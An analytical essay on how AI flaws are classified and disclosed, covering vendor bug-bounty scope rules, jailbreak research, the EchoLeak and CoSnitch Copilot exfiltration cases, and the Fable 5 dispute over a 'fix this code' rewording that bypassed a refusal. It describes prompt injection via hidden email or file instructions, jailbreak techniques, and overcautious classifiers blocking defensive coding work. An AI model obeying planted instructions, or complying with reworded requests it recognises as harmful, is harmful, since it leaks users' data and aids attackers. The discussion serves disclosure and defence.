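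Elsewhere, the January 2026 constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) attributes the change to Claude's difficulty applying the earlier guidelines to situations they did not mention. OpenAI also leaves room for judgement, through defaults that users can override and lists of considerations for grey areas. Relying on judgement may well produce better behaviour, but it makes it harder to establish that a model acted "contrary to specification". For example, two careful readers could disagree about whether a model that helped with a penetration test had weighed the principles badly.

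Chan adds that pressure to show good adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out whatever they expect to be difficult. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications, so outsiders had to guess other developers' rules.

### Broken rules, missing rules and bad rules

When a model breaks a sound rule, the developer is at fault for the training. The user may also be at fault for seeking the harm, but the model cannot be held responsible for its conduct. Claude Opus 4 is an example. Nobody at Anthropic thought that a model should shop for nuclear material when instructed to in a system prompt, and the company traced part of the problem to its own omission.

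If no rule covers a request, the model doesn't break one by complying, and the fault lies with whoever was responsible for writing the rules. That fault is more serious if they could have foreseen the case. A developer that never imagined a new use of its product has a better excuse than one that received complaints about it for months. OpenAI admits that no specification can anticipate everything, and compares its own to a constitution that needs case law to fill it out.

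A rule can also be wrong. In 2025 OpenAI compared public views on model behaviour with rankings based on its Model Spec. People agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience. OpenAI then adopted some proposed changes to the text. A model that followed the old version of a changed passage was working as designed, and the people who approved that version were responsible for the result.

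Strictly speaking, a bad rule produces unwanted compliance only when the rule differs from what the developer intended. If a company meant to allow an answer that others condemn, a model that gives it is doing what the company wanted. The objection is then to the company's values, and neither retraining the model to follow its specification nor a security patch would address it.

### Good values and false information

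A person of good character can still do harm when somebody lies to them. A locksmith who opens a flat for a man with convincing forged papers is unlucky, or perhaps careless, but not wicked. Similarly, a model may give dangerous information to someone who falsely claims to be a doctor. If jailbreaks work this way, bad values don't explain them.

The reply is right about some cases, in which better values would not supply the facts the model lacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. It usually cannot check, as the locksmith could by telephoning the landlord. Research on role confusion, summarised by Willison, suggests that a model can also misjudge whose words it is reading.

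In other cases, no one deceives the model about anything that matters. The dark-web system prompt stated its purpose to Claude Opus 4. GPT-4 answered a harmful request written in a computer encoding, so it must have decoded the request well enough to do so.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they were deceived, using probes, which are simple detectors trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used this method to study a jailbreak that takes control of the start of the model's answer. On one small model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%, yet the internal signal of harm remained at full strength. Three other models showed the same pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that recognition of harm becomes easier to detect as a harmful answer goes on. In these cases,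 the model complied even though information that the request was harmful was available inside it, which looks much more like a failure to act on a rule than an honest mistake.

However, a probe shows only that a signal is present, not that the model uses it as a person uses knowledge. *HARC* (2026) also found that the pattern varies with the technique. One well-known role-play prompt left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. A technique that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both, leaving the model's internal state much like its state for innocent prompts. The disguised request is like showing the locksmith forged papers, while the role-play prompt is like persuading the locksmith to help.

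A deceived agent can still be at fault for being too easy to deceive. We expect a pharmacist to check a prescription for opioids more carefully than a request for cough drops. A developer can likewise train a model to apply a stricter standard to dangerous requests and to refuse the most dangerous ones whoever asks. Anthropic's ban on bioweapons assistance, for example, is meant to hold whatever the user says. If deception gets a model to break such a rule, the training is still at fault. The argument that the model was deceived is strongest for requests that would be harmless if the user were honest, such as many in cybersecurity.

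### Misuse that no model could recognise

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take the point about missing information much further in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a swindler sends a message that lures the reader to a malicious page or attachment. The message may say only that a project is due and that the recipient should open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

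They see the same pattern in disinformation, where someone can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context afterwards. So they argue that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. They also favour reviewing accounts after the fact, because an analyst who can see hundreds of queries has far more evidence than a model that sees one.

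Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. The same problem affects tools such as Grok that edit pictures of real people. A developer can still refuse all nudity, and many do, because refusing harmless requests is tolerable for nude images but not for emails.

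Their argument is mainly about ordinary-looking requests, not jailbreaks, which they consider potentially fixable. The developer never intended the model to refuse an ordinary-looking email, so writing one for a swindler is not unwanted compliance, even though the swindler has broken the usage policy. This limits how much misuse better alignment could prevent. The alignment view may be right about why a model helped with a weapon, but a model with flawless values would still help with a great deal of fraud.

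*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but objects to the blanket conclusion, since some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. That seems right, and the appropriate level depends roughly on how much the request itself reveals. A model asked to write a reminder about a deadline has no way to know that a swindler will send it. The early Claude Opus 4 had a system prompt about dark-web shopping and a user asking for weapons-grade nuclear material, which was enough context to refuse.

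## The case for sorting by what was breached

Many people who handle reports about AI models judge each incident separately and call it a security flaw only if it meets a certain test. The most common test is whether the incident crossed a *security boundary*, a limit that a system is supposed to enforce between parties with different rights, such as two customers whose files are on the same servers. An assistant that emails its owner's files to a stranger has crossed a security boundary, but a chatbot that explains a nerve agent to the person who asked has not, even if other people are badly harmed as a result.

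### Willison's distinction and the vendors' rules

Under Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking doesn't require an application. These definitions sort attacks by how they work, which isn't quite the same as sorting them by whom they hurt. Suppose a shopper persuades a store's help assistant to print its hidden system prompt. By Willison's definition this is prompt injection, because the developer's text was trusted and the shopper's was not, even though no other customer has lost anything.

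Vendors mostly care about whom an attack hurts. Under Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), an attack was out of scope if it affected only the attacker, for example when a manipulated answer was "only shown to the attacker". Severity rose if the answer reached other users or was used in decisions about them. Microsoft still wanted reports of the excluded cases, but through each product's feedback channel, as with "other non-security bugs".

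Under its current criteria, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability.

Microsoft now also has a separate track for reports of harmful content. It classes them as in or out of scope, with no severity rating, and considers how deep the model's answer went and whether the information was available elsewhere. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own entry, which covers information "not readily available publicly". Microsoft therefore classes the weapons jailbreak as harmful content rather than as a vulnerability.

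Google's early rule was closer to a test of uplift. Google (2023) excluded harm "already possible with other tools", such as getting a chatbot to answer a harmful question when the answer is already online. That would not have excluded a jailbreak that gave somebody new help. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the AI reward programme that Google announced in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues outright. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data, and covers leaks of sensitive information. The exclusion of prompt injection presumably applies to the technique on its own, since hidden instructions are an obvious way to cause such a leak.

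Meta asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models and gives extracting training data as an example. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, says a report about a coding agent should show the agent reaching something outside the repository (the store of code) it was assigned to, or its changes going in without the required review.

xAI divides reports differently. In a contact file marked as valid until June 2026, xAI directed both prompt injection and jailbreaking to its safety team, and kept its bug bounty for flaws in its products. An email that takes over someone's assistant would, on a plain reading, go to the same inbox as a chatbot's advice on nerve agents. That inbox is the one from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

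Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such rules in the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data or failures of authorisation accepted reports of them. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. These numbers are small, and several companies have since changed their rules, but the pattern fits the boundary test well. Vendors readily accept a flaw when a report describes it by the security property it breaks, and it matters little whether an attacker obtained a customer's data through a database or a chatbot.

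### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google's reasons, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, include that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. According to SecurityWeek, Google also does not consider its reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants the programme to bring in security and abuse reports quickly, and asks people to report content through tools inside its products, where it can collect details such as the model and the context.

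The point about format gives Google a decent reason not to pay for jailbreaks. A model can give bad answers in endless variations, and a company that paid for each one would spend much of its time arguing about duplicates. But that doesn't excuse the lack of a proper place to report serious jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a legal form that promised no action. Neither gave them a way to describe a method that works across many questions, as opposed to a single bad answer.

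Other vendors give similar reasons. Piao and colleagues found eight that cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that said the model was behaving as expected, and five that said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. In the vendors' defence, Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The comparison works well for a chatbot that polishes hate mail, but less well for one that supplies a weapons recipe, because a spell-checker doesn't provide technical information.

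In *Jailbreaking*, Van hamme, a security researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, writes that companies don't care about jailbreaking, "and we cannot (entirely) disagree". Van hamme gives two reasons. The first is that attackers take the easiest route, and downloading an open model that someone has already stripped of its safeguards is easier than trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot and keep up with its new defences. The second is that a successful jailbreak yielded little that people couldn't find in a textbook or an online community.

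Van hamme called the second situation temporary, and it has largely passed. The essay's newest references are from 2024, and models have since become able to help with cyberattacks in ways that no textbook can. The point about open models still applies, but only to tasks that an open model can do. An attacker who needs the abilities of the best commercial model has a reason to jailbreak it.

### How Microsoft has applied the test

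Microsoft's handling of reports about Copilot, its AI assistant, shows the boundary test in use. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how it worked. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions and pulled sensitive data from internal files. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

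This is almost exactly the background case of the assistant that emails its owner's files to a stranger, and Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability. Microsoft told Goldman it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. The fix took five months because Microsoft found more problems in May, after a first attempt in April. Microsoft lists EchoLeak under a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software flaws. Aim calls this kind of flaw a "scope violation", in which someone tricks a model into exposing data it isn't authorised to handle. The term emphasises permissions and applies whether or not the model said anything objectionable.

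A later flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes how one click on a malicious link could make the assistant collect data from a victim's connected email and calendar and send it to an attacker. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The flaw also has a CVE number, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

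The way Varonis found this flaw complicates the boundary test, because it shows that output confined to one user's session can still be a step towards harming another user. Its researchers kept asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible, and the answers, which only they saw, helped them build one. If they had reported just that conversation, Microsoft could have dismissed it as affecting nobody but the person asking.

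Microsoft rejected four other reports about Copilot from the security engineer John Russell. Two described ways to leak the system prompt, one showed how to get a forbidden file type past the upload filter, and one involved running commands in the isolated environment Copilot uses for that purpose. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's reply that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to TecnetOne, a technology company, Microsoft found that none of the behaviours crossed a defined boundary, gave access to unauthorised data or affected anything beyond the user's own session.

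Most of Microsoft's answer follows from its published criteria. They explicitly exclude leaked system prompts, and commands that stay inside an isolated environment don't cross its boundary. The upload filter is a harder case because it is a deliberate restriction, and Russell bypassed it. Microsoft's answer makes sense if the filter protects only the uploader's own session. Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs, so accepting them can't be an unavoidable limit of language models. That is a fair point about quality, since it shows that Microsoft could build a stricter assistant, but it doesn't show that anyone's data was exposed.

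*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, a report from Tenable, another security company, is the hardest to reconcile with the test. It describes planting instructions in a project folder. When a programmer opened the folder and asked Copilot Chat for anything, the assistant could follow the planted instructions and send the contents of a file to an outside website. The attack didn't work every time, and the user had to approve some of the steps. Still, a stranger's instructions caused data to leave the user's machine, which seems very similar to EchoLeak.

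In October 2025 Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the design of Workspace Trust. This feature lets users of Microsoft's code editor declare whether they trust the files in a folder. On this view, a user who trusts a folder has accepted the risk of what is in it. Nearly three weeks later Microsoft told Tenable that it was sharing the data with its engineers, but Tenable's advisory still lists no planned fix.

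Programmers open other people's projects all the time, and someone who trusts a folder enough to work on it has hardly agreed to let an assistant send files to a stranger. So consent doesn't clearly distinguish this case from EchoLeak, whose victim had agreed to nothing. Microsoft patched the August 2026 flaw even though its victim had clicked a link. Where a boundary lies therefore depends on what the vendor thinks its users have accepted, and the vendor has an interest in the answer. Vendors should probably get an outside opinion on this more often than they do now.

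### Agreement, harm and a possible fix

A different test appears in Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, whose first version dates from 27 August 2026. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, so it has to decide what to do with flaws in other organisations' products. It divides them into "security vulnerabilities" and "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

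- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it for meaningful uplift, and this could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

None of these refers to a boundary between users. Traditional security flaws generally qualify, and so does what Transluce calls a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, the most severe and most widely condemned. Some of these weaknesses relate to high-priority dangers such as offensive hacking or biological capabilities. Others, like universal jailbreaks, are broad enough that someone could use them for such purposes.

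The condition about agreement keeps disputes over taste and politics out of the security category. If half of a model's users think it should write a crude joke about a president and half think it shouldn't, a security team can't settle the disagreement with a patch. The condition about harm requires a malicious person, so a chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions would normally count as a behavioral flaw even if the user came to serious harm. Behavioral flaws can therefore be serious, and Transluce puts mental health, manipulation and the sexual grooming of minors in that category.

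For security vulnerabilities, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and then wait no more than 60 days before publishing, if the system is publicly available. The two can agree on a longer delay when the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. They might often need one, because EchoLeak took five months to fix and the later Copilot flaw about eight, even though both were leaks of a kind that security teams recognise easily.

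With behavioral flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would protect the public. This last consideration is the best argument for having two categories. Publishing a working universal jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone misuse the model, whereas reporting that a chatbot flatters people in distress gives criminals very little and may help a parent choose a different product.

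The condition about a fix is a stranger part of the definition, because a weakness is no less dangerous when nobody knows how to repair it. A universal jailbreak that nobody could fix would fail the condition, yet Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. Presumably Transluce expects developers to be able to block most of them.

It makes more sense as a rule about waiting. If a developer can't fix a problem, 60 days of silence only delays the bad publicity. Transluce handles the remaining danger with a separate exception that lets it withhold details that would mostly help malicious people. It mentions open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can patch the copies already in circulation.

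OpenAI's safety bug bounty uses a similar idea. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for some of them. But a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm may earn a reward if it has "discrete remediation steps".

### One category for every flaw

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) and Longpre and colleagues (2025) prefer not to make people sort their findings before reporting them. They use "flaw" broadly, to cover security holes, bias, misuse and other failures. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose *coordinated flaw disclosure*, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs, with an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and vendors. Longpre and colleagues want a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every affected company.

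They worry that a process built only for security vulnerabilities leaves people no way to report other serious problems. Piao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared vendors' policies with a public database of AI incidents. Content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which covers embarrassing chatbot answers more than quiet data leaks, so the true mismatch is probably smaller, though this bias would have to be very large to explain all of it.

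Sorting is also hard for an outsider. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a shopping app may not know which company built the underlying model, whether the app's developer changed its safeguards, or what either company meant the model to refuse. Piao and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models their vendors don't control. A finder who must choose between "security" and "safety" before sending a report has to guess at facts that only the companies have. A wrong guess can also matter legally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that promises not to sue security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks that a programme excludes.

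An obvious drawback of a single category is that somebody still has to sort the reports. A company that receives reports of leaked customer records, a weapons jailbreak and a rude poem through the same form must still send them to different people and deal with some of them that night. A wide category can therefore work alongside the other tests. It changes who applies them and when, and a report that fails one is no longer dropped.

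Some organisations have moved partway in this direction. Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays for both kinds of finding, but its *Program Scope* lists unauthorised actions under applications and jailbreaks that affect only output under models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, an open-source tool from July 2026 that routes reports to CERT/CC for coordination. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor content problems and give people a dedicated way to report them, but stop short of asking vendors to include these problems in the scope of their bounties.

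### The four cases under each test

The four background cases show where the tests disagree.

| Case | Boundary test | Transluce's conditions | One category of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields weapons instructions | Not a vulnerability | Security vulnerability if severe enough, useful to an attacker and fixable | Reportable |
| Hidden text makes an assistant send out files | Vulnerability | Security vulnerability | Reportable |
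| A plain request gets a forbidden answer | Not a vulnerability | Depends on the answer | Reportable |
| A request near the edge of the rules succeeds | Not a vulnerability, unless someone else's data is involved | Behavioral flaw | Reportable, though people may dispute that it is a flaw |

Every test gives the same result for the assistant that sends out files, but Transluce's condition about a fix may not hold for the whole class of such incidents. EchoLeak meets the condition because Microsoft could close the particular route it used, though that didn't remove the general weakness. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require redesigning how AI agents are built, because they process trusted and untrusted text together.

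The boundary test and the argument from adversaries most clearly give different results when a model complies with a plain request. The user tried no trick, and only the user saw the answer. The absence of a trick makes no difference under Transluce's conditions, which concern what a malicious person could do with the weakness. Serious help with a biological weapon could therefore count as a security vulnerability, while a limerick full of swearing would be a behavioral flaw at most.

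The request near the edge of the rules fails Transluce's condition about agreement almost by definition. A wide category at least lets people report the disagreement, but it doesn't settle who is right. A panel like the one Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee suggest would need some written rule to judge by.

The sharpest conflict is over weapons instructions. The boundary test ranks them lowest, below even a leaked calendar, because no one has reached another user's data. Yet they could do the most harm. A leaked calendar might embarrass someone or help a burglar, while a working chemical weapon could kill people who have never used the chatbot.

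Defenders of the test can say that it identifies when a company has broken its promise to keep other people from getting at its customers' data, and that it was never meant to rank harms. A weapons answer would then be a grave matter for a different team. This position is coherent and fits the narrower definitions of security.

The problem with the phrase "own session" is that it describes only where the answer appeared, and the answer's effects can spread further. Some colour photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes. A person who defeats that feature makes the copies in their own office and affects no other photocopier owner. But the feature is meant to protect shopkeepers, who aren't the photocopier company's customers. A refusal to explain nerve agents is also meant to protect people other than users, so asking whether another user was affected will always miss them.

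That doesn't make every jailbreak a security vulnerability. Most produce output that harms nobody outside the conversation, and vendors seem right to exclude those. Transluce's test handles the dangerous minority more sensibly, because it takes account of people outside the system and still requires real uplift. Applying it also takes more judgement. A triage team can usually check whether data left someone's account, but it needs a chemist to say whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

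A vendor could use both tests, one for what it owes its users and one for danger to everyone else. Microsoft partly does this in its separate content track, where it has an entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and considers whether the information was already public. But that track has no severity ratings, so Microsoft's published criteria don't rank help with a nerve agent above a slur if both are in scope.

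## The Fable 5 dispute: was any rule broken?

People can break or bypass a rule only if it is clear what the rule forbids. Many cybersecurity rules lack the clarity of, for example, a ban on explaining nerve agents. In June 2026, the US government, Anthropic and an outside security expert disagreed about whether one behaviour of Claude Fable 5 had broken any rule. The dispute kept the model offline for more than two weeks.

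### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else could use Fable 5, whose classifiers block risky requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

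Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, wrote a report on getting past the safeguards. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She describes the researchers' tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. The instruction "fix this code" worked, and the researchers then converted the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches.

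Anthropic gives a slightly different summary, in which the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. A script that tests a patch often has to try the attack that the patch should stop, so the two descriptions may well fit the same output.

Accounts differ on how the findings reached the White House. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them in a phone call. The Financial Times, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy raised only broader concerns about advanced models.

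An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. An administration official said that officials had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. The directive required Anthropic to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

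Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the company couldn't offer the model under these terms, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. Officials say it brushed off their concerns. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take the model down (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

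Talks continued for the rest of the month. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

The three parties read the same behaviour like this:

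| Who | What "fix this code" amounted to | Was a rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A way past the barrier between the public and Mythos's cyber abilities | Yes, and it threatened national security |
| Anthropic | A narrow jailbreak into a deliberately wide safety margin | Technically, with almost no danger |
| Moussouris | An ordinary defensive request | No |

### The government's reading

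The government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes, so its case has to be pieced together from leaks, officials' remarks and later testimony. Lutnick's letter contains little of that case. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy, and their story, reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters report that the letter did mention a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

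Outside the letter, one official told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, argued that the bypass defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He also argued, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. CyberScoop reported that the administration also reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

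The best statement on the record is the July testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) quotes Kessler as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, so this doesn't quite contradict the government's case, but it doesn't help it.

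Anthropic's own statements support the government's case more strongly. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models "present significant risks", and recalled its earlier position that it would release such abilities to everybody only once it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". Fable 5 was available to the public only because of those safeguards. Within days, researchers found a request that the model refused in one wording and largely fulfilled in another. Mowshowitz thinks the government was wrong, but he explains its argument well by comparing the incident to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The bear's escape matters much more than the fact that it attacked nobody this time.

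Some officials went further, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. Nothing in Moussouris's description of the Amazon report supports that. Mythos is notable for finding several flaws by itself and chaining them into a complete attack, and Kahn points out that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock this ability. Perhaps another company found something worse, but on 12 June Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

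The rumour that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos deserves less weight. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly on this suspicion. Anthropic replied that officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak, and Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that traces the concern to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's reading and the safety margin

Anthropic called the Amazon technique a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and later a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards. To illustrate, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly an attack). The scores below are invented, but the reasoning is Anthropic's.

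1. Requests above 80 are clearly dangerous. An example is a request to build a chain of exploits. Anthropic blocks them.
2. Requests between 50 and 80 are clearly about cybersecurity but could come from a defender. Anthropic's example is finding security vulnerabilities. It blocks these as well.
3. Classifiers make mistakes, so a cut-off at exactly 50 would let through some dangerous requests that happened to score 45. Anthropic therefore sets the cut-off lower, at 35, say. Requests between 35 and 50 are probably harmless, and they make up the safety margin.
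4. For Fable 5, Anthropic lowered the cut-off again, perhaps to 15. The classifier now misses fewer dangerous requests and blocks many more harmless ones.

A prompt that gets past the cut-off has bypassed the classifier, but the response it obtains may fall anywhere on the scale. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous zone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is worse. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

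Anthropic was assessing its own work, so the comparison with other models is important. It confirmed that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, as well as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had already made a version of this argument to officials on 12 June but did not persuade them.

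The comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing special from Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what somebody else could get. Amazon's test code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, and weaker models could find them too. We learn little from such an easy test about how the models would compare on harder code, where the same three words might have gotten more out of Fable 5.

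Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to test how much the Amazon technique helps attackers. It would use valuable software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, and the experiment would compare their results with those of people using the weaker models. Mowshowitz expects no meaningful uplift, because an attacker would still have to work out the flaw from the patch and then build the exploit. That seems likely for a novice, but an expert might find the patch a decent head start.

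Anthropic's classification also leaves some doubt about which line the researchers crossed. Its example of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities, which is what the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to do. Taken literally, the example puts the technique past the margin and in the ambiguous zone. Anthropic's wider description of a minor jailbreak allows for this, but its diagram's caption describes minor jailbreaks as staying within the margin.

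Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. It blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more often.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit, so the new classifier withholds almost nothing about the flaws in Amazon's report. It makes sense only as protection against what Fable 5 might do with harder code. The government was worried about that, but it was not the danger Anthropic had found in the report.

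### Moussouris's reading

Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers helping with this the most valuable thing AI can do for them. Willison agrees, adding that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Moussouris also argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

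Anthropic had asked Moussouris for her opinion, so she was not a neutral referee chosen by both sides. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company wasn't paying her. Many of her colleagues reached similar conclusions without having read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn quotes the letter's claim that Mythos-class models are good at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

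The difficulty with her reading is that an attacker can make the same request. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. An attacker could paste in someone else's open-source program, ask for repairs and then attack anyone still running the unrepaired version. Calling the request defensive describes its wording and usual purpose, but we still don't know what this user will do with the answer.

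The Amazon researchers chose the second wording after the first one failed. This comes fairly close to meeting NIST's definition of misuse enablement, which requires someone to circumvent a restriction deliberately. A programmer who types "fix this code" because the code is broken clearly does not meet it. If the rule depends on the user's purpose, the same prompt and answer are a bypass for the researchers and ordinary work for the programmer.

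Moussouris was at least right about the harm to defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defensive coding and debugging requests now go to a weaker model whenever they trip Fable 5's new guardrails. She adds that most of the organisations affected will never qualify for Mythos.

### What counts as an exploit

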